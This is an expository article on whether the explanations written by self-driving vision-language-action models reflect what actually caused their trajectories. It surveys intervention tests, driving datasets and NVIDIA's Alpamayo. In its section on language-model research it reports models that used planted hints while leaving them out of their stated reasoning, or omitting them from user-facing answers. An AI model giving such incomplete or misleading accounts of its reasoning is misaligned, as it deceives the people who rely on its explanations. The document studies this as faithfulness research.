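# Faithfulness of natural-language explanations produced by driving models

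## What it means for a driving explanation to be faithful

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces both language and physical actions. In a self-driving car, the action is usually a trajectory, the model's planned path for the next few seconds, given as a series of positions. The language is often a sentence or short paragraph about what the car will do and why, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing". Researchers call such text an explanation, a commentary, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought (text a model generates step by step before its final output). The word "rationale" covers all of these.

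A rationale is faithful if it reflects what caused the trajectory. An unfaithful one can do harm even when the car drives well, because people act on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a vision system that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the text will look for the wrong fault. Of 37 recent papers on autonomous robots that used chain of thought, Barez and colleagues found that 14 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows how the model reached its output.

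### Where the text stands in the model

The earliest systems produced text after the action, or at least separately from it. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that narrated the scene while a conventional controller executed the driving commands. The narration did not feed into the steering, so it could describe the driving, well or badly, but not affect it.

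Other models produce text and trajectory in parallel. When choosing models to test for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) noted that OmniDrive's planning component does not take the rationale as input. Both outputs draw on the same images and may agree for that reason alone.

Many recent models generate the text first and feed it into the trajectory decoder, which converts the model's computations into positions on the road. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent small movements of the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a single sentence, and then a trajectory generator separate from the language model produces the path.

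A driving model can produce a rationale before its trajectory without the rationale affecting the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues write the process as two steps, in which the model draws a rationale *c* from p(*c* | *x*), then a trajectory *a* from p(*a* | *c*, *x*). Here *x* is everything the model receives about the scene: the camera frames, the ego state (the car's own speed, heading and recent motion) and any text prompt. Because the second step also depends on *x*, the model can base the trajectory on *x* alone, in which case p(*a* | *c*, *x*) is the same whatever *c* is. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the same point about language models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*: a model samples its reasoning before its answer, but that doesn't mean the reasoning causes the answer.

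*CASE* (2026), a paper on training language models, diagrams two paths from instruction to answer, one through the reasoning and one direct. In driving, the corresponding paths run from scene to trajectory, one through the rationale and one direct. The direct path is hard to remove because a sentence such as "slow for the pedestrian" does not specify how many metres the car should travel in the next second or how far it should keep from the kerb. The decoder therefore also needs the images and the ego state, and much driving needs little beyond these inputs. For example, a car doing 15 metres per second on an empty road will be about 15 metres further on a second later, regardless of the text.

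The diagram also shows why agreement between the text and the trajectory is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. The scene is a common cause of both, so they can match over thousands of drives without either affecting the other.

### Plausible, grounded, consistent, faithful

Four properties of a rationale are easy to confuse. A rationale is plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. It is grounded if its claims about the scene are true and the model's cameras could see what it mentions. It is consistent if the trajectory carries out the maneuver it states. It is faithful if it reflects the actual cause of that trajectory. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness at a time when many papers on language processing conflated them.

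Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk at 8 metres per second. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, and a van ahead begins to brake. The model outputs a trajectory that slows the car and the explanation "slowing for the pedestrian", but the van's brake lights alone caused the model to choose that trajectory.

The sentence is plausible because a passenger who looks up sees a pedestrian and feels the car slow. It is grounded because the pedestrian is really there and in view of the cameras, and it is consistent because the trajectory slows as described. It is still unfaithful, because the car would have slowed just as much without the pedestrian, and without the van it would have driven past the pedestrian at full speed. Anyone who believed the sentence would wrongly conclude that this car yields to people at crosswalks.

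An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded, or grounded without being consistent. If the model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes because of it, "slowing for the pedestrian" is faithful but ungrounded, and it is still useful to an engineer. If the pedestrian is real but the car carries on at speed, the same explanation is grounded but inconsistent. It can hardly be a good account of the action, since it describes one the car did not take. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) therefore treats agreement between text and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model can produce text that is consistent at every step while computing its trajectory without using that text.

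Each property needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people to judge the explanation, grounding by comparing the text with the images, and consistency by comparing the text with the trajectory. None of these tests measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judges for that purpose, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring against human-written reference answers, because such answers reflect what people think the model should have done.

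An explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the system works.

### The text as a cause, and the text as an accurate report

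An explanation can still be "faithful" in two senses. It can name the actual cause of the car's action, or it can itself help produce that action. Suppose the rationale in the example instead reads "slowing for the braking van", and the van was the cause. The rationale is then faithful in the first sense. It is also faithful in the second if the van's brake lights affected the trajectory through the text, from image to sentence to trajectory. In that case the sentence is a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect, and replacing it with "road clear, keep speed" would make the car keep its speed.

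But the decoder may equally have received the information about the brake lights directly from the images. Replacing the sentence would then not change the decoder's output, even though the explanation was true. Lanham and colleagues accept that post hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is settled, can still be faithful, but they worry that it has more ways to be unfaithful.

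An explanation can also cause an action while misreporting what in the scene led to it. Suppose a model has learned in training to write "pedestrian" whenever a crosswalk is in view. When someone is standing at the kerb, that text enters the decoder and makes the car slow, but the model wrote it because of the crosswalk, and the person had no effect on the action.

Which sense of faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone who wants to correct a car's driving by editing its explanation needs the explanation to be a mediator, meaning that it affects what the car does. An investigator who wants to know what the car reacted to needs an accurate report, and may not care whether the cause affected the driving through the explanation.

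Barez and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if the conclusion depends on the reasoning steps and the text includes every critical cause. They also require soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows proper standards, but less strictly, because an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the demand for disclosure often gets too much weight. Any short text compresses a computation across a whole network, so it will leave things out, which is different from getting them wrong. If both the van and the pedestrian contributed to the braking, a sentence that names only the van is incomplete, whereas naming the pedestrian would be false if only the van contributed. This distinction matters a lot for rationales of about ten words, because nearly all of them are incomplete. It therefore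 helps to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which model, which task and which kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Barez and colleagues defend holding a model's explanations to a standard that nobody applies to human drivers, who also make up reasons afterwards. They argue that people's accounts in critical fields face cross-examination against other evidence, while readers often accept a model's text without checking it. Training can also push a model, by design or by accident, towards text that leaves out what drives its behaviour. Engineers are also allowed to inspect the inside of a model, which they may not do to a person.

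### Editing the text and changing the evidence

Both basic tests are interventions: change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see what follows.

In one test, the experimenter edits the text, for example replacing "slow for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear, keep speed", and has the model decode a new trajectory with the images and ego state unchanged. If the trajectory changes to match the new text, the text can steer the car, but this does not show that the original text was right about the scene. The trajectory may also change merely because the edited input is unusual, a problem that Barez and colleagues regard as unsolved for this kind of test. Manalu and colleagues partly address this by also feeding in a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracting the change it causes.

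If the trajectory stays the same when the text is changed, that is evidence that the content of the text did not matter in that scene. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because networks can often produce the same output in several ways, and one can take over when another fails.

The other test changes the camera images. The experimenter erases the pedestrian and reruns the whole model to get a new rationale and trajectory. If the car slows as before, the pedestrian was not needed for the slowing, though a van was also braking and either might have been enough alone. If the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian was a cause, but the test does not show whether the effect went through the rationale. Turpin, Michael and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), distinguish two forms of this test, which check whether the output responds to what the explanation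 relies on and whether it also responds to things the explanation leaves out. In the crosswalk example, the experimenter would erase the pedestrian in one run and the van in another.

Run together on the same scene, the two tests separate the senses of "faithful":

| Editing the text | Erasing the named object | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory changes | Trajectory changes | The text can steer the car, and the named object was a cause |
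| Trajectory changes | No change | The text can steer the car but misreports what prompted the action |
| No change | Trajectory changes | The report is accurate, and the cause acted by another route |
| No change | No change | The text only narrates |

Even the top row does not show how much of the object's effect passed through the text. Zaman and Srivastava measure that share in language models with causal mediation analysis. They add a hint to a question and split its effect on the answer into a direct effect and an indirect effect through the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they show the model the hinted question with the reasoning it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they show it the original question with the reasoning it wrote under the hint. A driving version would remove the pedestrian from the images, then pair the edited images with the original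 rationale for the direct effect and the original images with the new rationale for the indirect effect.

### What research on language models found

These tests came out of work on chatbots answering multiple-choice questions. Turpin and colleagues biased the input to two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They either arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always "(A)" or added a remark that the user thought a particular option was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, one mentioned the bias. When asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, Claude 1.0 ordinarily explained that shooting from outside the eighteen is part of soccer. With the biased input, it explained that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or to golf.

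Turpin and colleagues also gave reasons not to expect faithful explanations by default. Training does not reward a model for reporting its reasons accurately, and the human explanations it learns from are incomplete and often written to persuade. The second problem applies to driving models that learn from human commentary.

Lanham and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The effect depended heavily on the task. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less than smaller ones did.

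From 2025, attention moved to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic slipped hints into questions for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. These rates are uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for R1, using different questions, hints and classification methods. It also compares a model's working text with the answer a user reads. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its working texts and in none of its answers. A car that shows passengers a tidied version of its rationale could likewise omit influences that its working text mentions.

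Leaving a factor out of an explanation may be weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. When Zaman and Srivastava ran their mediation analysis on reasoning that never mentioned the hint, part of the hint's effect still passed through the text in most settings.

The most suggestive finding for driving is that a small model's answers depended more on its written reasoning when the questions were harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of the model's reasoning and made it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad knowledge exam and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The easy questions involved a different kind of error, but the rate still rose with difficulty when the kind of error was held fixed. If driving models behave similarly, a rationale given on an empty motorway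 probably doesn't affect what the car does, while one given at a blocked junction may. This is a guess, since Jia and Mu did not test driving models.

Anthropic's result looks like the opposite, since its models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Both results can hold because they concern different senses of faithfulness. Jia and Mu measured whether the text constrains the answer, which they distinguish from whether it reflects the model's internal computation. Anthropic measured whether the text reports a known influence. On a harder task, the text may affect the answer more but be less likely to report what influenced it.

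### Measuring how far a trajectory moves

In these language-model tests, the outcome is usually a letter that either changes or stays the same. A trajectory nearly always shifts a little, so driving researchers need to measure how far it shifts. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their end points.

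In the crosswalk example, each plan has one position per second for four seconds. The car will be 8, 16, 24 and 32 metres from its starting point if it keeps its speed, or 7, 12, 15 and 16 metres if it slows. The gaps between the two plans are 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres. The ADE is their mean, 30 / 4 = 7.5 metres, and the FDE is the last gap, 16 metres. If the paths also differ sideways, each gap is the straight-line distance, so a point 3 metres further ahead and 4 metres to the left is 5 metres away.

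Researchers most often use the two measures to compare the model's trajectory with a human driver's, and a small number means good imitation. In a test of faithfulness, they compare the model's trajectories before and after the intervention, and a large number means the intervention had a strong effect, whether it made the driving better or worse.

Neither ADE nor FDE shows whether a car ended up ahead of or behind the path it is compared with. A car that speeds up and reaches positions of 9, 20, 33 and 48 metres also differs from the constant-speed path by 1, 4, 9 and 16 metres, so it has the same ADE and FDE as the car that brakes. An experimenter who changes "keep speed" to "slow down" in the text and finds an ADE of 7.5 metres has shown that the edit changed the trajectory, but still has to check the trajectory to see whether the car slowed down.

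## Explanations written by people: the Berkeley dataset and Wayve's driver commentary

A driving model learns to write rationales from examples, so if the people who wrote the examples were guessing why a car braked, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce their guesses. In one early project, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, paid online workers to explain driving they watched on video. In another, the British company Wayve recorded its own drivers talking as they drove.

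### What the Berkeley annotators saw

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset. It has 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, about 40 seconds each and more than 77 hours in total. The annotators were online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test. Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine being a driving instructor, mark the start and end of each action, and write what the driver was doing and why in separate boxes. A typical entry pairs "The car is moving into the left lane" with "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The dataset has over 26,000 such pairs.

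Annotators wrote the explanations from video, and nobody asked the drivers for their reasons. The annotators saw the view through the windscreen, but they couldn't see the car's mirrors or where the driver was looking, and they didn't know the driver's plans. They could also pause the video and move back and forth through it, so they could see what happened later in a scene before explaining an earlier action. Suppose a driver slows to read a street name, and two seconds later a pedestrian steps into the road. An annotator who has watched the whole clip may well write "slowing for the pedestrian", although the pedestrian appeared too late to be the cause. NVIDIA's researchers later criticised older datasets for this kind of error when they built their own for Alpamayo.

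Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are post hoc rationalizations, but argue that visible evidence is usually enough, since a right-turn sign explains a right turn whatever the driver was thinking. This is a fair defence of the annotations as a record of why people typically act as they do on the road. But Kim and colleagues wanted to explain a neural network, and a network trained to copy human driving may react to different things from the humans it copies. Better-informed annotators would explain the driver's actions more accurately, but their explanations still would not show what the network reacts to.

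### Pointing the explainer at the controller's evidence

Kim and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on a system's internal state and represent what caused its behaviour, from rationalizations, which justify the behaviour afterwards. They aimed to build a model that produces introspective explanations, even though all its training text consisted of rationalizations.

Their system has two parts. The controller predicts an acceleration and a change of course from dashcam images and the car's recent motion. It divides each frame into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and represents each region *i* by a list of numbers, *x*ᵢ. It gives each region a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Researchers call this weighting attention.

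The explainer writes the sentence. It always receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, and Kim and colleagues compared three ways of supplying it with visual information:

- With strong alignment, the explainer uses the controller's own weighted sums.
- With weak alignment, it computes its own weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
- In the rationalization version, it computes its own weights without any penalty.

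The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log βᵢ), where α are the controller's weights and β are the explainer's. In a version of the earlier crosswalk scene with only two regions, the braking van and the pedestrian, the controller might give the van 0.8 and the pedestrian 0.2. If the explainer does the reverse, the penalty is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83. The penalty is zero if the explainer's weights match the controller's, so training pushes the explainer to base its sentence on the van.

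Kim and colleagues trained the controller and froze it before training the explainer, so its explanations cannot affect the driving and can be faithful only as accurate reports.

Alignment seems to make the explanation better in some scenes. In one clip, the controller gave weight to the car ahead, and the aligned versions generated "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalization version gave that car little weight and generated "because it's turning to the right".

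However, aligned attention shows only that the driving and the text draw on the same parts of the image, not that they have the same cause. Kim and colleagues concede that a region can have a high weight without influencing the output. In earlier work, Kim and John Canny tested which highly weighted regions affected a driving network's output, and could discard about 60% of the highly weighted pixels. In this paper, Kim and colleagues left that test for future work.

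Even an image region that does influence the car may contain several possible reasons for the car's behavior. The region with the van shows the van's brake lights and distance, and perhaps a traffic light behind it. The explainer imitates annotators' wording, so it could output "because the light is red" when the controller had responded to the van.

Some causes are not in the image. Kim and colleagues' controller used four frames plus the car's motion and navigation data, and its mean error in predicting acceleration was two-thirds lower than that of an earlier attention model that used one frame and none of those data. An attention map cannot show the influence of the car's own speed, and few annotators would think to write that a car kept going because it was already moving. To find out what the controller responded to, Kim and colleagues would have had to change its inputs and rerun it,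 but they evaluated the sentences instead.

### How Kim and colleagues scored the explanations

Kim and colleagues compared the generated explanations with the annotators' using BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, which measure overlap in words and short phrases. CIDEr gives less weight to phrases common throughout a dataset. On a variant of CIDEr, the rationalization version scored 61.99, the best strongly aligned version 66.09 and the best weakly aligned version 69.52.

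Alignment may account for only part of that gain. Kim and colleagues also trained the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions in both of the best aligned versions, but not in the rationalization version. Without that extra training, weak alignment scored 64.19 and strong alignment 62.24, at most about two points above the rationalization version. Concentrating the attention also made the controller slightly worse, raising its mean acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

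Human judges then rated explanations for 250 video intervals, with three judges for each. At least two of the three accepted the explanation for 66.0% of intervals (about 165) with weak alignment, 64.0% (about 160) with the rationalization version and 62.4% (about 156) with strong alignment. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Even with a larger sample, this would not have tested faithfulness, because the judges could not tell what had influenced the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment received a low rating because the controller may attend to places where, for example, a stop sign could have been, which would confuse an explainer restricted to the same evidence.

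### Drivers who talk while they drive

In 2023, Wayve announced LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving scenes and answers questions about them. According to Wayve's *Robot car talk*, the training data came from expert drivers who commented as they drove. The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* describes the data as images, speech and driving actions recorded around London.

This method has two advantages over BDD-X. First, the speaker is the driver, who knows the route and has looked in the mirrors. A driver can say "moving over because I need the next left", where someone watching the video could only guess the reason. Second, drivers who speak as they act can't use later events to explain earlier ones, as an annotator who can replay the video can.

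Wayve called LINGO-1 an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that its output did not control the car. The Decoder listed integration into the vehicle's control system among the remaining technical challenges. Wayve therefore overstated what the model did when it said that LINGO-1 could explain what had affected "its driving decisions". When someone asked LINGO-1 "Why did you slow down?", the answer was about driving that LINGO-1 had not done. The Decoder also reported that the model had reached 60% of human drivers' accuracy, more than double its first results, and that it sometimes gave wrong answers.

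LINGO-2, announced in 2024, combined driving and commentary. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model converts camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model uses these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, to produce both a trajectory and a commentary, and the car's controller then carries out the driving. In Wayve's demonstration, LINGO-2 followed a route, changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights.

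Unlike LINGO-1, LINGO-2 therefore comments on its own driving. A demonstration drive can show that the comments are consistent with the maneuvers, but not that the comments affect them.

By 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Wayve autonomous car* described LINGO as the first language-driving model tested on public roads. It said that Wayve's engineers, "and eventually passengers", could ask the model to explain its decisions or to drive in a certain way. Even if such requests change how the car drives, the model's own explanations may have no effect on its driving. Wayve has since moved towards mass-market cars, and Nissan is due to use its AI for driver assistance by 2027. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* notes that the company's hands-free cars in London have had safety drivers, as the law requires.

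### How well people can report their own reasons

Recording drivers instead of onlookers helps only if drivers know why they act. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned whether people do in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of psychology experiments. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters asked.

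Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what would make someone act that way, rather than by remembering what went on in their minds. As evidence, they pointed out that observers often suggested the same reasons as the participants. If this holds for driving, a Wayve driver explaining a stop may draw on much the same common knowledge as a Mechanical Turk worker watching it on video.

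Other psychologists thought the conclusion too sweeping. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that researchers should ask when people can report their mental processes accurately, not whether they can. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon partly answered that question in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can reliably report what they are attending to if they speak while doing a task. Reports are less reliable when people speak afterwards or have to give reasons, because they then have to infer things they never attended to. People also have little to report about highly practised skills, which they carry out largely without attention.

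Wayve's drivers spoke while driving, as Ericsson and Simon would recommend, but they also gave reasons, and much of expert driving is habitual. "Pedestrian on the left" is good evidence that the driver noticed a pedestrian, but "slowing because of the pedestrian" is weaker evidence of what made the driver slow down. This is only a reasonable expectation, because it applies general findings to a task these psychologists did not study.

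### What a model learns by imitating such text

Imitation training adjusts a model to make each word of the human-written explanation more probable. It doesn't take into account what actually caused the model's own driving, so the model does best by learning how often people give each reason for a given maneuver in a given kind of scene. Suppose annotators attributed 70 of 100 stops at junctions to a red light and 10 to a pedestrian. When the image is unclear, a model trained on those clips will do best by favoring "because the light is red", whatever made the car stop.

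The explanations in BDD-X are heavily skewed towards a few everyday reasons. Counting all forms of each word, they mention "traffic" 7,486 times, "light" 6,116 times and "pedestrian" 649 times.

In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of 16,392 BDD-X explanations. Each explanation combines an action with its reason, and the average length is 13.8 words. They used three GPT models to sort the explanations into 32 driving contexts. Following another vehicle, obeying traffic signals and keeping to the speed limit made up a substantial part of the dataset, while roundabouts and road closures were rare.

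They then analysed the grammar and found that a few sentence patterns covered most of the explanations within each context, and that many patterns recurred across contexts. The most common pattern is an agent and a verb, optionally followed by an object or direction and a cause, as in "The car slows down to let the pedestrian cross". Vocabulary was also predictable, with "light", "red", "green" and "stopped" common in explanations about signals, and "clear", "road" and "street" common in those about keeping to the speed limit.

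The boundaries between contexts are less certain than the overall pattern. The GPT models' labels matched 91.45% of the labels that two human annotators had agreed on independently, but only 60.22% of those the annotators settled by discussion. Many explanations fit more than one context.

Zadeh and colleagues consider the regularity useful for design, because a car could choose from a small set of templates and fill in the details. It also makes it easy to produce a convincing explanation without knowing the cause. A system given only the fact that the car has stopped at a junction could fill in "because the light is red" and often be right about the scene.

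This kind of guess can score well on text-similarity metrics, as a check by Kim and colleagues shows. They took 165 clips for which two annotators had described the action in identical words, and compared the two annotators' reasons, which scored 200.72 on CIDEr. When they instead used a reason written for a different video with the same action, the score was 136.72, or 68% as high.

Marcu, Chen and colleagues at Wayve (2023) built *LingoQA*, a dataset of questions and answers about driving videos, including questions about why the car acts as it does. They trained one language model on the text alone. They compared it with GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that received five video frames but no training on the dataset, and with people who saw a single frame. A separate classifier, Lingo-Judge, estimated how many answers were correct.

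| Who or what answered | Correct answers | BLEU | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without images | 38.8% | 10.1 | 15.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4V with five frames | 59.6% | 6.3 | 12.35 | 42.82 |
| People with one frame | 81.8% | 10.64 | 15.01 | 64.45 |

The model without images scored higher than GPT-4V on all three similarity scores but gave far fewer correct answers. It also scored slightly higher than the people on METEOR. It outscored GPT-4V because it had trained on the dataset's style of answer, which GPT-4V had not seen.

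Similarity scores have some value, since across 17 models their rankings correlated with human ratings at between 0.835 and 0.876, compared with 0.95 for Lingo-Judge. When the question is why a car acted, Lingo-Judge can only check whether the model gave the reason a person would give, because it receives the question, a human answer and the model's answer, but not the video. Marcu and colleagues state that they tested question answering, not driving decisions.

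### Who or what wrote the other datasets

Later datasets relied more on software and on fixed questions. *DRAMA* (Malla, Choi and colleagues, 2023) contains annotators' descriptions of the risks in 17,785 two-second clips from Tokyo. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) contains questions and answers about real street scenes from the nuScenes dataset and simulated scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. *CoVLA* (Arai, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) contains software-generated captions for 10,000 half-minute clips, also from the Tokyo area.

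| Dataset | Who or what wrote the text | What the writer knew about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DRAMA | Annotators, answering set questions and writing free text | The driver braked in every clip |
| DriveLM, street scenes | Mostly annotators, using question templates from five experts | They worked on key frames from recorded drives |
| DriveLM, simulator | Software, filling in sentence templates | It had the simulator's data and the rules that had triggered each action |
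| LingoQA | Driving operators and annotators, with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 expanding their notes | They worked from recorded drives, many chosen because the car changed its behaviour |
| CoVLA | Rules applied to sensor data, then a video-language model | The rules used the car's recorded motion, and the model used three seconds of video |

Choosing clips by their outcome encourages annotators to find a reason for that outcome. Malla and colleagues kept only clips in which the driver braked, and annotators labelled 95.95% of these clips risky. Some of the drivers must have been responding to a real hazard, but an annotator who expects a hazard may also find one in a clip where the driver braked out of habit.

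In LingoQA, the original note may be as short as "following lane, pedestrian on a zebra crossing, should stop". The word "should" expresses a judgement about good driving, which is not necessarily why the driver acted. GPT-3.5 then rephrased and extended the questions and answered them, so the finished text also reflects how a language model words a plausible reason.

The simulator half of DriveLM is the exception, because its explanations are based on known causes. The driver is a program, PDM-Lite, which sets its target speed according to the vehicle ahead, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. Sima and colleagues recorded which rule triggered each action and generated the text from that record. These explanations are more trustworthy than any a human observer could write, but they only explain PDM-Lite's driving. A neural network that learns to imitate both the driving and the text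 may slow down for other reasons while still outputting PDM-Lite's. PDM-Lite also takes its information directly from the simulator, so the text could mention an object that isn't visible to the network's cameras.

CoVLA's captions also include invented details, such as a wooden fence. But Arai and colleagues' experiment with them is useful evidence that text can affect a trajectory. Their model normally writes a caption and then predicts a trajectory. When they replaced the model's caption with the dataset's, average displacement error fell from 0.955 to 0.814 metres and final displacement error from 2.239 to 1.655 metres. At one junction, the model planned a right turn after writing "turning right", but planned a straight path when given the dataset's caption, "moving straight".

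The caption in that experiment described the maneuver the human driver had made, so part of the improvement came from giving the model the answer. Arai and colleagues also found the largest errors where the two captions differed in words such as "deceleration", "left" and "turning", which all describe the maneuver. The experiment does not show whether the trajectory would change if the caption described the same maneuver but gave a different reason for it.

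## NVIDIA's Alpamayo: how a rationale is trained and tied to the trajectory

Alpamayo is a family of driving models from NVIDIA that can write a short rationale and then plan a trajectory. NVIDIA publishes the models' weights, so outside researchers can edit the text or the images and rerun the model. Most of the experiments in later sections use an Alpamayo model for this reason. The main technical account is *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes a new kind of training data, a decoder that takes in the rationale along with the images, and a reward for trajectories that match the text.

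### Faults in the older explanations

Wang and colleagues criticise the explanations in earlier datasets, with examples from DRAMA, CoVLA and the newer Impromptu VLA. Some explanations are vague about what the car should do. One describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car and ends "Please be cautious", which could mean braking, moving over or carrying on. Others cite superficial factors, such as sunny weather or a wide road, which may be true but don't explain why the car did one thing rather than another.

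The remaining fault, which Wang and colleagues call causal confusion, is the hindsight described earlier, in which labellers explain an action by something that happened after it. A driving model receives only past observations, so training on such text teaches it to state causes for which its input contains no evidence.

### Five steps from video to rationale

NVIDIA's own dataset, Chain of Causation, uses a labelling procedure with five steps, each aimed at one or more of these faults:

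1. Select clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, such as stopping for a light or moving over for an obstacle. On an uneventful stretch of road, a labeller has little to write about except the weather and the road, so this step reduces superficial reasons.
2. Find the keyframe, the moment just before the decision. For most reactions this is half a second before the car starts to slow or move sideways. The keyframe separates the past from the future, which guards against causal confusion.
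3. List the things that could have influenced the decision, using only the two seconds before the keyframe. This also guards against causal confusion.
4. Choose the decision from a fixed list, with seven options for speed and eight for steering, and at most one of each. "Be cautious" is not on the list, so this step deals with vagueness.
5. Write a rationale that links the decision to the listed factors that led to it and omits everything else. This removes superficial factors that got through the earlier steps.

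Human annotators work with a tool that keeps the past and future parts of the clip apart. A second annotator checks each label, and experienced auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them. But people verify only about a tenth of the data. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest, and for these models the separation depends on a prompt telling them to look for causes in the earlier two seconds. The paper's dataset has 700,000 video segments.

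The procedure doesn't remove hindsight completely, because both people and GPT-5 use the six seconds after the keyframe to choose the decision in step 4. That is reasonable for naming the maneuver, but several of the options also include a reason. "Lead obstacle following" means keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, while "yield" means slowing for someone with priority, such as a pedestrian. In the earlier crosswalk scene, with a van braking ahead and a pedestrian at the kerb, the car would slow in much the same way for either, so a labeller would have to guess which option applies. Under NVIDIA's checklist, labellers should prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, to a background condition, such as a red light further on, but this doesn't help when both possible causes are immediate.

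To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causal factors and the link between them in 2,000 samples. Its answers agreed with human evaluation 92% of the time. The structured rationales scored 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. This is a large improvement in the text, but GPT-5 was grading the kind of label it also writes, and neither it nor the human evaluators knew what the driver had reacted to.

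### How the rationale reaches the trajectory decoder

Wang and colleagues write the model's input and output as one sequence:

[*o*_image, *o*_egomotion, Reason, τ]

The camera images and the car's recent motion come first, then the rationale, then the trajectory τ, and each part depends on everything before it. The trajectory has 64 positions, one every tenth of a second.

As the language model processes this sequence, it stores lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which later computations use to look up information. The trajectory decoder, a separate network, receives this store for the images, the motion and the rationale. It starts from random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, and refines them in about ten steps:

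*a*ₜ₊δ = *a*ₜ + δ · *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, Reason)

Here *a*ₜ is the current draft, *o* stands for the images and motion, δ is the step size and *v* is the correction the decoder computes. A simple model of vehicle motion then turns the accelerations and curvatures into positions.

Because *v* takes *o* as well as the rationale as input, the scene can still affect the trajectory directly. Image information can also pass through the rationale's token positions without appearing in its words. The language model computes the keys and values for a word such as "slow" partly from the images, so those keys and values may carry information about the van even if the sentence mentions only the pedestrian.

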